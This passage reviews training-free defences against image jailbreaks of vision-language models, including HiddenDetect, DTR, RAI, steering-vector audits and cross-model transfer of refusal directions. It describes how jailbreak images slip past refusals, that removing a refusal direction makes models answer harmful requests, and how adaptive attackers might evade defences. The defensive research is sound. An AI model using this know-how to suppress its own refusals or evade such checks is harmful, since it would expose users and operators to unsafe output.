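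SafeSteer aims to reduce side effects on ordinary requests by confining its steering vector to a "safety subspace", the few directions that matter most for safety. DACO uses a large dictionary of concepts, each with its own direction, so an operator can weaken a harmful concept while leaving others alone. Its full version is not training-free because it trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into a few active features.

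### HiddenDetect: looking for refusal words

An operator can also read the hidden states without changing them. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses them to flag a dangerous request before the model writes anything.

The decoder converts the hidden state into word scores after the last layer. HiddenDetect applies the same conversion to earlier layers. If words such as "sorry" score highly in the middle layers, a refusal may be forming there, even if the model goes on to answer.

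Preparation takes four steps:

1. Run the model on harmful requests with images, and list the words that often appear in its refusals.
2. Convert the hidden state at each layer into word scores, and add any refusal-related words from the top five. Repeat until few new words appear.
3. Make a refusal vector with one number for each word in the vocabulary: 1 if the word is on the list and 0 if it isn't.
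4. Run a few safe and unsafe prompts, and choose the range of layers where the refusal signal separates them better than it does in the last layer.

The published list has 20 entries, including "illegal", "unfortunately" and "warning". For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the chosen layers were 16 to 29.

When a request arrives, HiddenDetect calculates a score for each chosen layer *l*:

score at layer *l* = cosine similarity between the word scores at layer *l* and the refusal vector

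HiddenDetect then calculates the area under the line joining these scores. Suppose there are three layers, and a harmful request scores 0.010, 0.020 and 0.014. The area between the first two is their average, 0.015, and the area between the last two is 0.017, so the total is 0.032. A harmless request might score 0.005, 0.007 and 0.006, for a total of 0.0125. With a threshold of 0.02, HiddenDetect would flag only the harmful request. The operator can then block it, but the method cannot steer the model towards a better answer.

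Jiang and colleagues tested HiddenDetect on LLaVA-1.6-7B, CogVLM and Qwen-VL. For MM-SafetyBench, the AUC was 0.997, 0.991 and 0.910 respectively. For FigStep's images, it was 0.846, 0.823 and 0.764. The average over four test sets was higher than for any of the other detectors in the main comparison, including CIDER and JailGuard, on all three models. (The comparison lists JailGuard as needing training, although it only alters the input and compares the answers.)

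HiddenDetect's near-perfect result on MM-SafetyBench is hard to reconcile with Zou and colleagues' finding that simple classifiers could separate safe and unsafe image requests only about 65% of the time. Zou and colleagues used an older LLaVA model, but the choice of harmless examples may matter more. Their harmless requests had the same formats as the harmful ones, including drawn text, whereas Jiang and colleagues took theirs from MM-Vet, whose questions and pictures look quite unlike an attack. HiddenDetect may therefore have benefited from differences in format as well as in harm.

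XSTest, which contains only text, is a harder test because its safe prompts are meant to sound dangerous. HiddenDetect's AUC on it was 0.868 for LLaVA.

Detection depended heavily on the choice of layers. In a separate test on FigStep's images, the AUC was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers and 0.502 without the chosen layers. Jiang and colleagues also found that the refusal signal peaked later for jailbreak prompts with generated pictures than for text-only ones, and that attacks with later peaks succeeded more often. In the last layer, many harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones. The signal appears in the middle layers and then fades, which fits Wei and colleagues' view that a model can detect harm and still answer.

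HiddenDetect is training-free. It is image-aware because a different picture changes the hidden states it reads, and model-specific because its refusal vector must match one model's vocabulary and its range of layers comes from that model.

### Dynamic Token Reweighting: turning visual tokens down

The methods described so far use the hidden state of a whole request, usually at its last token. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead weakens the individual visual tokens that make a request look safe. The method, DTR, gives every visual token a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 leaves the token unchanged, and a weight near 0 almost removes it.

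DTR starts with a direction *d*, the average hidden state for 32 harmless text prompts minus the average for 32 harmful ones. For each new request, it looks for weights that minimise:

loss = position along *d* + λ × distance from the original hidden state

A lower position along *d* means the model represents the request as more harmful. The distance term, with λ set to 0.1, limits how much the search changes the hidden state. All weights start at 1, and a few steps of gradient descent adjust them. DTR then deletes the tokens with the lowest weights, and the model answers using the remaining tokens.

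The idea is that an attacker has pushed a harmful request towards the harmless side, so changing the weights can push it back. An ordinary question, such as one about a holiday photograph, was never harmful, so there is less of a shift to reverse. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 100 attacks from HADES and 100 ordinary questions from MM-Vet. The attacks moved much further along the direction, mostly within the first few steps.

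DTR is a borderline case of a training-free defence. It never changes the model's weights and needs no training before use, but it runs gradient descent on every request to find token weights that it then discards. The operator's serving software must therefore be able to compute gradients, which calibration and simple subtraction don't require.

Jiang and colleagues compared DTR with earlier defences, using GPT-4o as the judge. These are attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in per cent. The HADES images combine a generated picture with optimised noise, drawn text or both:

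| Defence | HADES: picture | HADES: picture and noise | HADES: picture, text and noise | MM-SafetyBench: picture and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 75.3 | 80.8 | 78.2 |
| CoCA | 22.5 | 17.7 | 34.9 | 42.7 |
| ShiftDC | 18.1 | 61.3 | 32.4 | 14.5 |
| AdaShield | 5.2 | 1.6 | 10.3 | 11.8 |
| DTR | 4.7 | 2.4 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

ShiftDC did badly against images with noise, which supports Jiang and colleagues' objection that a caption leaves out subtle changes to an image. It did better when the image also contained drawn text, perhaps because the caption could then repeat the harmful words.

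AdaShield stopped nearly as many attacks as DTR, so DTR's advantage is mainly in ordinary use. On a LLaVA model built on Llama 2, the MM-Vet recognition score stayed at 50.3 with DTR and fell to 36.2 with AdaShield. However, DTR lowered the mathematics score from 29.2 to 23.8, a loss of nearly a fifth that the paper calls negligible.

DTR may be less effective against an attacker who knows how it works. Jiang and colleagues approximated such an attack by removing the tokens with the highest or lowest weights and checking the model's answers. They did not optimise a new image against the defence, so their test is weak evidence that DTR would withstand a determined attack.

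### Risk Awareness Injection: making danger more visible

By contrast, Risk Awareness Injection (RAI) strengthens the visual tokens that might show something dangerous. In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the language model already recognises dangerous words but that visual tokens represent the same ideas too weakly. In Qwen2-VL, they found that visual tokens from successful attacks were less similar to risk words than those from attacks the model refused.

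RAI takes words such as "violence" and "illegal" and looks up the vector that the model itself uses for each. It compares every visual token with every risk word by cosine similarity. If the similarity passes a threshold, RAI changes the token:

new token = old token + similarity × risk-word vector scaled to length 1

Suppose the threshold is 0.05, and a token has a similarity of 0.08 to "fraud" and 0.02 to "violence". RAI adds 0.08 times the "fraud" vector and nothing for "violence". If several words pass the threshold, it adds a vector for each.

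It does this once, before the first decoder layer. In tests on Qwen2-VL-7B, changes at deeper layers harmed the model's perception more. Changing 0.5% to 1% of the visual tokens was enough, or about three to six tokens in an image with 576.

The attacks that succeed are those whose visual tokens least resemble risk words, so RAI's way of choosing tokens may make it add the least where the model is most vulnerable. An attacker could try to make an image whose tokens all stay below the threshold.

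RAI's reported results are nevertheless strong. On JailBreakV, it cut the average attack success rate from 49.2% to 2.8% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, and from 18.8% to 2.6% for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. The two models' MM-Vet scores fell by only 0.1 and 0.2 points. On video, it cut the success rate of harmful queries against Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 26.6% to 2.0%.

The comparison of RAI with other defences on MM-SafetyBench is not reliable. Wherever the undefended model's attack success rate is above zero, ShiftDC's rate is 30% of the undefended rate and AdaShield's is 45%, apart from rounding. These ratios hold across models, image types and kinds of harm, which would almost never happen in separate experiments. RAI's own results for DeepSeek-VL-7B follow the same pattern, at about 15% of the undefended rate. Wang and colleagues don't explain this, so readers can't tell from the table whether RAI is better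 than ShiftDC.

RAI is training-free, and it is image-aware because the picture determines which tokens it changes. Whether it is model-specific depends on whether the operator stores the risk vectors or the list of words they represent. The vectors work only in the model they come from, but the list can be reused, and looking up its vectors in a new model takes almost no work. The operator would still need to check the threshold, because visual tokens in another model may be more or less similar to that model's risk vectors.

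## When a defence is tied to one model

Most defences that change hidden states are model-specific in some way, but the term covers three different problems. An operator about to switch models needs to know which one applies, because each requires a different response.

### Three meanings of "model-specific"

A defence may need access to the model's internals. For example, a defence that subtracts a vector from a hidden state cannot be applied through an interface that returns only text.

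A defence may also store something that works on only one model, which is the subject of the third classifying question. Using such a defence on a new model requires repeating the calibration or training.

A defence method may help some models and not others, even when the operator fully recalibrates it for each one. The operator can only find out which models it helps by testing.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between the last two with text models. The researchers took a model's average hidden state on harmful instructions and subtracted its average on harmless ones. Removing the resulting direction from the hidden states made the model answer harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, including a request for three health benefits of yoga. The method worked on all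 13 chat models they tried, but each model needed its own direction.

Other recipes have carried over less well. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods of steering text models on up to 36 models from 14 families. Earlier studies had tried these methods on only a handful of models. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse. None of the three methods is a refusal defence, but the result is a good reason to doubt any steering method tested on a narrow range of models. That includes CMRM, which Liu and colleagues tested on three models that all use Vicuna as their language decoder.

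These three meanings help with the puzzling labels in the audit by Yin and colleagues, which marks only the image-conditioning shift as model-specific:

| Candidate | Needs internals | Stored item works on one model only | Benefit varies by model | Audit's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-conditioning shift | Yes | Yes, for the one pair tested | Yes | Model-specific |
| "Ignore the image" instruction | No | No | Yes | Not |
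| CMRM-like | Yes | Probably | Yes | Not |
| ShiftDC-like | Yes | Probably | Yes | Not |
| Random control | Yes | No, a new vector for each prompt | No benefit on any | Not |

The label doesn't match any of the three meanings. Yin and colleagues most likely applied it only where they had tried and failed to move a vector to another model. If so, the "not" beside the CMRM-like and ShiftDC-like candidates means "not shown", and an operator should assume that both need recalibrating.

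### How the audit compared the defences

Yin and colleagues used five open models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B. They tested each at an early, a middle and a late layer, giving 15 combinations of model and layer.

The attacks came from FigStep, HADES, JailBreakV and MM-SafetyBench. The researchers kept only the prompts that a model refused as text, then used half for calibration and half for testing. Each cell had 47 to 65 test prompts, so one prompt changes a cell's result by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

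For a given prompt, every subtracted vector had the same length, so the candidates that alter hidden states differed only in the direction they subtracted. In a dedicated test, the image-conditioning shift clearly beat the random control in 13 of the 15 cells, or 11 after correcting for the 15 comparisons. The two clear failures were at early layers, in LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2-VL-2B.

The researchers measured utility loss on 98 multiple-choice questions about Chinese culture from MMBench, and again on 190 English questions. They estimate that differences below about 2 points on the Chinese set and 1.4 points on the English set are noise.

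The audit left out one published defence, which it calls VLMGuard, because the developers had not released its trained discriminator. This appears to confuse two methods with similar names. The paper it cites, *VLM-Guard* (2025), describes no trained discriminator. That method computes its direction from the differences between hidden states for 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions, so the audit could have included it. *VLMGuard* (2024) is a different method that does train a classifier. The omission matters because VLM-Guard has been tested only on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where it cut the success rate of harmful questions with a blank image from 34% to 6%. That result does not show whether the method works on other model families.

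These are the averages over the 15 cells, in percentage points, with utility loss from the Chinese questions:

| Candidate | Refusal recovery | Utility loss | Cells on the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore the image" instruction | 26.7 | 1.4 | 9 |
| ShiftDC-like | 25.9 | 0.6 | 7 |
| Image-conditioning shift | 21.9 | 0.1 | 7 |
| CMRM-like | 17.1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Random control | −1.0 | 0.7 | 2 |

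A defence is on the Pareto front if no other defence beats it on both refusal recovery and utility loss. At the early layer of Pixtral, for example, the instruction recovered 52 points of refusals and lost 4 points of accuracy, while the image-conditioning shift recovered 28 and lost no accuracy. Neither beats the other on both measures, so both are on the front. The ShiftDC-like candidate is not on the front, because it reduced refusals and was slightly less accurate than the shift. Several defences can share a front, so the counts add up to more than 15.

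Recovery varied greatly between cells, which the averages don't show. It ranged from 0 to 60 points with the shift and from −9 to 69 points with the ShiftDC-like candidate.

The shift's effect also depended on the type of attack. Across all 15 cells, it raised the refusal rate from 41% to 66% on FigStep and from 44% to 70% on JailBreakV. On MM-SafetyBench, which supplied almost half of the test prompts, the rate rose only from 5% to 22%. The ShiftDC-like candidate did better than the shift on every set except JailBreakV.

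### Which defence suits which model

Yin and colleagues conclude that no candidate is best everywhere and make a recommendation for each model family. They recommend the image-conditioning shift for Pixtral, the instruction for Qwen2.5-VL and the ShiftDC-like candidate for Qwen2-VL-2B, each of which was on the front in all three of that model's cells. For LLaVA-1.5 they recommend either the image-conditioning shift or the ShiftDC-like candidate, which were each on the front in four of six cells.

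Averaging the cell results within each family shows how much protection is behind those choices. The figures are points of refusal recovery. The audit tried two wordings of the instruction, one plain and one emphatic:

| Family | Shift | Plain instruction | Emphatic instruction | CMRM-like | ShiftDC-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17 | −4 | 9 | 10 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 16 | 35 | 32 | 10 | 9 |
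| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13 | 13 | 27 | 19 | 44 |
| Pixtral | 47 | −1 | 57 | 36 | 18 |

Every candidate defence that helps at all helps some model families far more than others, even though the researchers recalibrated each vector for each model. Results also differ between the two Qwen models, so a defence may not transfer even between models that share a brand name.

The individual recommendations are less certain. On LLaVA-1.5, the ShiftDC-like candidate and the shift tied in the count, although the ShiftDC-like candidate recovered many more refusals (29 points against 17). They tied because the shift lost slightly less accuracy on the Chinese questions. On the English questions, the ShiftDC-like candidate's average accuracy was no lower than without a defence.

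Counting cells also gives weight to settings nobody would use, because an operator who steers a model picks one layer, presumably the best. On Qwen2.5-VL, the shift recovered 32 points at the late layer and the emphatic instruction recovered 34, a difference of one prompt in 65. The instruction is still the easier choice on that model, but its lead in all three cells makes the gap in protection look wider than it is.

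### The "ignore the image" instruction

The instruction has the highest average in the audit, 26.7 points, mostly because of its emphatic wording. It is formatted as a critical system message and tells the model that it must ignore the image. A plain version averages only about 8 points over the same cells. The plain version made refusals slightly rarer on both LLaVA models and did nothing useful for Pixtral, where the emphatic version was the most effective candidate. On Qwen2.5-VL, the plain version did marginally better than the emphatic one.

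An instruction is therefore easy to move to another model, but it may not help the new model. The count of nine cells also overstates how widely the researchers tested the instruction. The instruction acts on the prompt and not at a layer, so the three cells for each model are essentially one test repeated with slightly different prompts, and the 15 cells amount to five separate tests.

The models don't seem to literally follow the instruction to ignore the image. If Pixtral did, its accuracy on the English questions should fall towards the 38.9% it scored without an image. With the instruction, it scored 78.4%, the same as with no defence. Qwen2-VL-2B improved from 72.1% to 75.3%.

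Measurements at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B support this. Adding an image moved the hidden state an average distance of 20.1 from its text-only position. Including the plain instruction increased that distance to 22.3, and the emphatic one increased it to 24.1. With an instruction, the total displacement was also less aligned with the usual image direction. Yin and colleagues infer that the instruction adds its own change rather than removing the one caused by the image.

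That added change may simply make the model more likely to treat any request as unsafe. Zou and colleagues found that AdaShield's safety prompt moved the hidden states of both harmful and harmless requests towards the unsafe side in most layers. Nobody has made the same measurement for the "ignore the image" instruction. If the instruction works similarly, it could restore refusals without stopping the model from using the image, while causing some false refusals that multiple-choice questions would be unlikely to reveal.

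The accuracy figures are also incomplete, because Yin and colleagues don't state which wording they used when they measured utility. If it was the plain one, the table of averages combines the emphatic version's refusals with the plain version's accuracy, and the accuracy lost by using the effective wording is unknown.

### How far to trust the rankings

Pixtral is the clearest case of a recommendation that depends on a few questions. The audit's recommendation is the shift, because the instruction lost about 4 points of accuracy on the Chinese set, or four questions out of 98. The instruction lost no accuracy on the 190 English questions. It also recovered more refusals than the shift in all three cells, although by only one prompt in two of them.

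Recomputing every front with the English accuracy figures raises the instruction from 9 cells to 10, lowers the shift from 7 to 4, and leaves the ShiftDC-like candidate at 7. None of the shift's four cells is on Pixtral. The English set is larger and less specialised, so it is probably the better guide for most operators, and it gives little support to the shift as the first choice for any family.

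The random control is a useful check on the counting method. It recovers no refusals on average, yet it reached the front twice, both times on Pixtral. At layer 20 it made the model less safe, cutting the refusal rate from 18.8% to 10.4%. It still qualified because the model happened to answer 67 of the 98 questions correctly, compared with 65 under the shift and 64 with no defence. At layer 30 it beat the shift by one question. The counting method can therefore also put a weak defence on the front, and Yin and colleagues warn against relying on places that depend on differences this small.

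The CMRM-like candidate's accuracy figures are identical to the shift's in every cell, which also affects the counts. At the late layer of LLaVA-1.5-13B, the shift is not on the front only because the CMRM-like candidate recovered more refusals at the same reported accuracy. If those figures were copied by mistake, neither candidate's total is reliable.

A more serious problem is that the same defence got very different results in different runs. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the refusal rate with the shift was 61.9% in the dedicated test, 34.9% in the comparison with the other candidates, and 32.5% in a third run on 40 prompts. According to the audit, the comparison gave a lower figure than the dedicated test because it mixed calibration prompts with the held-out ones. But testing a defence on its own calibration prompts would normally make its results look better, and the undefended rate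 was 15.9% in both of those runs.

The discrepancy is large enough to change a recommendation. At the late layer of Qwen2-VL-2B, the shift recovered 79 points in the dedicated test but only 23 in the comparison, where the ShiftDC-like candidate recovered the most, at 69. The dedicated test included only the shift and the random control, so we can't know whether the other candidates would have gained as much from whatever caused the difference.

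How the researchers counted refusals matters even more. They searched for stock phrases at the start of each answer, citing Arditi and colleagues as precedent. But Arditi and colleagues searched whole answers of up to 512 tokens, and because phrase-matching can miss harmful content, they also had a guard model rate each answer as safe or unsafe. The audit adopted the phrase list but did not use a guard model.

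The image-conditioning shift's average recovery fell from 41 points to 8 when a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replaced the phrase search as judge. The two methods agreed on only 43% of labels, and the language model counted most undefended answers as refusals, which left little for the defence to recover. Either the language model labelled too many answers as refusals, or most of these attacks had failed even without the defence.

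The shift still beat the random control in 13 cells under the judge, so its effect seems to be real. But the researchers report judged scores for only those two candidates, and the ranking of all five depends entirely on opening phrases. This is a particular concern for an instruction, because a prompt can change how an answer begins without changing much else.

### Copying a vector to another model

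LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B are the only pair of models in the audit that come from different companies and have hidden states of the same size (5,120 numbers). Yin and colleagues calibrated the image-conditioning shift on each model and applied it to the other at three matching layers, using 20 jailbreak prompts per test.

Neither model's vectors raised the other's refusal rate. LLaVA's vectors lowered Pixtral's rate at every layer, from 30% to 15%, from 15% to 10% and from 15% to 0%, whereas Pixtral's own vectors had raised it to between 70% and 90%. Pixtral's vectors left LLaVA's rate at 40% each time. This second result is weaker evidence because even LLaVA's own vectors raised its rate only to between 45% and 55%, and each of the 20 prompts accounts for 5 percentage points.

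The two models' vectors were also nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities between 0.007 and 0.038. Two random vectors with the same number of dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.01. Yin and colleagues take the low similarities as evidence that the direction is specific to each architecture.

A low cosine shows that the vector can't be copied unchanged, but not that the models represent images differently. Suppose one model records the presence of an image in the first of two numbers, so its direction is (1, 0), and another records it in the second, so its direction is (0, 1). The cosine is 0, although both vectors mean the same thing. Rotating one model's axes by 90 degrees would make the vectors match. Nothing makes separately trained models arrange their numbers in the same order.

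Researchers have tried such translations on text models, with some success. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, ran the same prompts through each pair of models and looked for the rotation that best lined up their hidden states. They allowed only a rotation because a more flexible conversion could construct a refusal direction that the models did not share. One pair was Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B, which doesn't use attention. A harm detector built on Llama and rotated into Falcon-Mamba had an AUC of 0.75 on the hardest category of unseen prompts, compared with 0.78 for Falcon-Mamba's own detector. When they fitted the rotation to mismatched prompts, the rotated detector's AUC fell to 0.33.

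In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) run 300 ordinary "anchor" prompts through each model. They then describe any direction by its similarity to each of the 300 resulting states, rather than by the model's own coordinates. These 300 similarities mean roughly the same thing in every model. Described this way, directions for ten behaviours, including refusal, had an average cosine of 0.79 across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models. Gemma was an exception, averaging only 0.19 with the other four. A refusal direction built from other models raised the refusal rate of a new model by up to 46 points.

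Translated vectors work better in some models than in others, even when they come from a model of the same family. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) took a direction linked to harmful calls to external tools in a smaller model and converted it for a larger relative, fitting the conversion on harmless inputs only. Subtracting the converted direction cut harmful calls by 35 points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 8 in Ministral-3-14B. They found no usable setting for Qwen3.5-27B, because it made no eligible calls in the tuning data for the defence to prevent.

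Adding the direction to make harmful calls more common gave even less consistent results. In the Qwen model, the converted direction raised harmful calls by 76 points, while a direction computed in that model raised them by 1. In the large Llama model, the converted direction raised them by 28 points and the model's own direction by 77. A control direction built from shuffled labels raised them by 47 points in the same Llama model, more than the converted direction did, so some of the effect may have little to do with harm.

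None of these studies transferred an image-conditioning shift between models. Such a shift also depends on the model's vision encoder and connector, so the audit doesn't show whether a translated vector would work between LLaVA and Pixtral. For this defence, the answer matters little in practice, because fitting a translation requires running prompts through the new model and reading its hidden states, and an operator who can do that can recalibrate the shift directly. Translation is more useful when labelled examples are scarce. Bosco and Srinivasan found that, with the same few labels, a detector transferred from Llama caught 11 points more of the harmful prompts than one trained from scratch on Falcon-Mamba. They still had to choose the layer and strength separately for each model.

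### Comparing directions within one model

Cosines are easier to interpret within a single model, where both vectors use the same coordinates. In the audit, the cosine between the image-conditioning shift and the text-only refusal direction averaged 0.35, at least 15 times the value expected by chance. Values for individual cells ranged from 0.17 to 0.65.

Yin and colleagues calculate the chance that all 15 values would be positive by luck as about 1 in 33,000. That calculation treats the values as independent, but they come from only five models, two of them versions of LLaVA-1.5. Treating each model as one observation gives a chance of 1 in 32. The size of the cosines is better evidence than their signs, and it suggests that research on refusals in text is somewhat relevant to image jailbreaks.

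The two vectors partly overlap but aren't interchangeable. At the early layer of Pixtral, subtracting the shift recovered 28 points, while the text-only direction recovered 3. At the middle layer of Qwen2-VL-2B, the text-only direction did better, recovering 27 points compared with 15 for the shift.

The overlap may also depend on which refusals go into the calibration. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals and found that they differed. Safety refusals were more like one another than like refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the request was unclear. An operator who calibrates on a mixture of these could get a direction less relevant to jailbreaks.

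### The assumption that attackers don't adapt

All of the audit's results assume an attacker who supplies a jailbreak image but does not adapt it to the defence, and who doesn't know the stored vector, the calibration prompts or the layer. This is optimistic for a defence that an operator uses for a long time or shares widely, because an attacker who learns a fixed vector or a published prompt can keep testing inputs against it until one gets through. Yin and colleagues acknowledge the risk but leave measuring it to future work.

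Other researchers have begun to test steering against informed attackers. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a defence called NullSteer against images optimised by an attacker who knows its vectors and strengths. In text models, Bosco and Srinivasan let an attacker tune prompts against their detector and steering together. On Falcon-Mamba, the detector caught all 100 attacks, and 1% succeeded, compared with 15% without the defence. The same kind of attack weakened the detector on a transformer, so a defence that withstands an informed attacker on one model may not do so on another.

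## What each architecture and level of access permits

The audit covers less architectural variety than its title suggests. Yin and colleagues count four architectural families, but these are families of language decoder, such as Vicuna in LLaVA-1.5 and Mistral in Pixtral. All five of their models give the decoder an image in the same way, as visual tokens in the same sequence as the text.

Pixtral and the two Qwen models appear to pass visual tokens to the decoder along with the text tokens. Yin and colleagues loaded Pixtral through the same model class as LLaVA-1.5, which inserts the connector's output among the text tokens. The two Qwen models have their own code, but Wang and colleagues ran Risk Awareness Injection (RAI) on models from both series. RAI edits visual tokens just before the first decoder layer, so the models it ran on must have visual tokens at that point.

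The audit therefore can't show how its defences would work on a model that connects images differently. It also can't isolate the decoder's effect on differences between families, because the models' vision encoders and training differ too.

### Visual tokens in the text sequence

An operator with the weights of a LLaVA, Qwen-VL or Pixtral model can install every class of defence described so far. Moving a token-editing defence between these models requires the usual recalibration and software that finds where the image begins and ends in each request, because LLaVA-1.5 always produces 576 visual tokens but Qwen2-VL and Pixtral produce more for larger images.

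The same scheme applies to video, because the model also turns frames into visual tokens. On a set of harmful videos, RAI cut the attack success rate for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-7B from 29.3% to 3.2% when the question was harmful, and from 41.0% to 0.7% when the question was harmless and the danger was in the video. The second result matters more here, because a defence that read only the text could not have detected the danger.

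GuardAlign, which blanks out suspicious patches and strengthens attention to a safety prefix, also works on larger models of this type. Zhu and colleagues tested it on two InternVL2.5 models with MM-SafetyBench, using GPT-4o to score the safety of answers from 0 to 10. Scores rose by 0.35 to 0.45 points on the 38-billion-parameter model and by 0.82 to 0.98 on the 78-billion-parameter one.

Someone with access to the weights can also combine defences. Fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B for safety cut its rate of unsafe answers on SPA-VL from 46.0% to 13.0%, and adding GuardAlign cut it further to 9.4%. But GuardAlign alone cut the rate to 10.3%, so combining it with fine-tuning lowered the rate by only about one more point.

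### Compressed query tokens

InstructBLIP puts a small network between its vision encoder and its decoder. This network has 32 learned queries, each of which gathers information from the whole image, and the decoder receives the 32 results as visual tokens. The network also takes the user's question as input, so the same image can produce different tokens for different questions.

Defences that change the prompt or filter the input need no adaptation, though the JailGuard filter performed poorly when tested on this model. Defences that act on hidden states should also work, because the 32 image tokens join the text sequence and affect the text's hidden states, as LLaVA's image tokens do.

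The best evidence for this comes from CR-VLM, a method designed for a different purpose. *Steering to Say No* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces it to let operators choose which subjects a model refuses. A school, for example, might want a biology assistant that declines questions about anything else. CR-VLM trains a small network to adjust the hidden states of a frozen model.

Preparation starts with off-topic questions and their images. The researchers run each question through the model once as it is and once with a refusal such as "Sorry," already attached. The average difference between the two hidden states gives a refusal vector:

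target state = original state + λ × refusal vector

Attaching the refusal is useful because many of these models ignore an instruction to refuse, so the difference between hidden states with and without the instruction would mostly reflect its wording.

The small network learns to move the hidden states of off-topic questions to their targets and to leave those of permitted questions unchanged. It has a gate that should stay closed for permitted questions. Training penalises the network if its average changes to the two groups' hidden states point along the same line. Removing this penalty raised the share of permitted questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused from at most 9.5% to between 80.5% and 100%, depending on the subject. Training also uses the images alone to estimate how the hidden states should change, so that the network doesn't rely only on the words.

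The researchers tested four models on six choices of permitted subject, with 200 permitted and 200 off-topic questions for training and as many again for testing. These are averages over the six, in per cent, as scored by human evaluators:

| Model | Off-topic refused: instruction | Off-topic refused: fine-tuning | Off-topic refused: CR-VLM | Permitted refused: fine-tuning | Permitted refused: CR-VLM |
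|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11 | 46 | 96 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 3 | 52 | 93 | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Idefics3-8B | 4 | 26 | 88 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 5 | 91 | 90 | 18.5 | 3.3 |

CR-VLM worked almost as well on InstructBLIP as on the LLaVA models and on Idefics3, which also places visual tokens in the text sequence. Fine-tuning made InstructBLIP refuse slightly more off-topic questions, but also nearly a fifth of the permitted ones. When art theory was the permitted subject, the fine-tuned model refused 46.5% of permitted questions.

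CR-VLM is not training-free, and its network is model-specific. More importantly, Yang and colleagues tested it on ordinary science and university exam questions, not jailbreaks. The results show that a trained component can control refusals through InstructBLIP's hidden states, but they don't show that this control would work under attack.

Token editing seems less suited to InstructBLIP, although this is an inference. RAI normally changes at most 1% of the visual tokens, which for InstructBLIP would be less than a third of one token. Each InstructBLIP token also combines information from across the image, so weakening or strengthening one would affect more than the dangerous object.

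### Cross-attention

Llama 3.2 Vision uses cross-attention layers, each of which adds information from the image to the text tokens' hidden states.

RAI and Dynamic Token Reweighting (DTR) can't run on this Llama model as designed, because the sequence contains no visual tokens to edit. A developer could try changing the image features before the cross-attention layers use them. This might be a modest change for DTR, but RAI also compares visual tokens with the decoder's own vectors for words like "violence". Llama's image features never enter the decoder as if they were words, so there is little reason to expect that comparison to be meaningful.

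Subtracting a vector is still possible, because the text tokens have a residual stream. The operator would have to choose a layer after the first cross-attention layer, because before it an image barely changes the text's hidden states and the image-conditioning shift would be close to zero. MMAligner's calibration made this model refuse by shifting its hidden states, which is somewhat encouraging, but the audit's vectors remain untested on this design.

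GuardAlign has had a direct test. These are the percentages of unsafe answers on FigStep, as judged by a language model trained to recognise unsafe content:

| Model | No defence | ECSO | ETA | GuardAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.6 | 15.0 | 22.6 | 14.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 49.4 | 37.5 | 20.6 | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 45.2 | 38.4 | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| InternVL-Chat-1.0-7B | 47.4 | 41.2 | 17.4 | 12.5 |
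| InternLM-XComposer-2.5-7B | 22.6 | 16.6 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 41.6 | 35.2 | 8.2 | 3.5 |

GuardAlign removed about 92% of the unsafe answers from Llama 3.2 Vision and 64% from LLaVA-NeXT. The gap was smaller on MM-SafetyBench, where the rate of unsafe answers fell from 19.2% to 2.3% for Llama and from 30.2% to 7.3% for LLaVA-NeXT. Llama's cross-attention evidently does not prevent this defence from working. However, the two models had different safety training, so the larger proportional reduction on Llama may be unrelated to how it receives images.

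GuardAlign works on Llama 3.2 Vision, probably because it blanks out patches before the vision encoder processes the image and its attention change involves only text tokens. Zhu and colleagues describe all their models as joining visual tokens to the text, which is wrong for Llama 3.2 Vision, and they don't explain how they adapted the method. They presumably left the cross-attention layers unchanged, because those layers attend to the image, not the prefix.

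The measured success rate also depends on the scoring method. For four of their models, not including Llama, Zhu and colleagues also counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. By that count, 25.4% of FigStep attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B succeeded despite GuardAlign, compared with 3.4% under the judge. Many of the defended answers were apparently harmless but not refusals.

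### Joint training and image generation

Defences that restore text refusals assume that the language model learned to refuse before image input was added. Natively multimodal models such as Meta's Llama 4 instead learn from text and images together. Llama 4 still represents images as tokens in the decoder's sequence, so it should be possible to install every class of defence on it.

It is less clear whether the defences would help. A developer who trains on images throughout can also teach refusals with images throughout, which might leave a smaller gap for CMRM or ShiftDC to close. But Li and colleagues found the same dependence on text when they searched for neurons in natively multimodal models. This suggests that turning the picture into a caption could still restore some refusals, although they silenced neurons to study how refusals work and did not test a defence.

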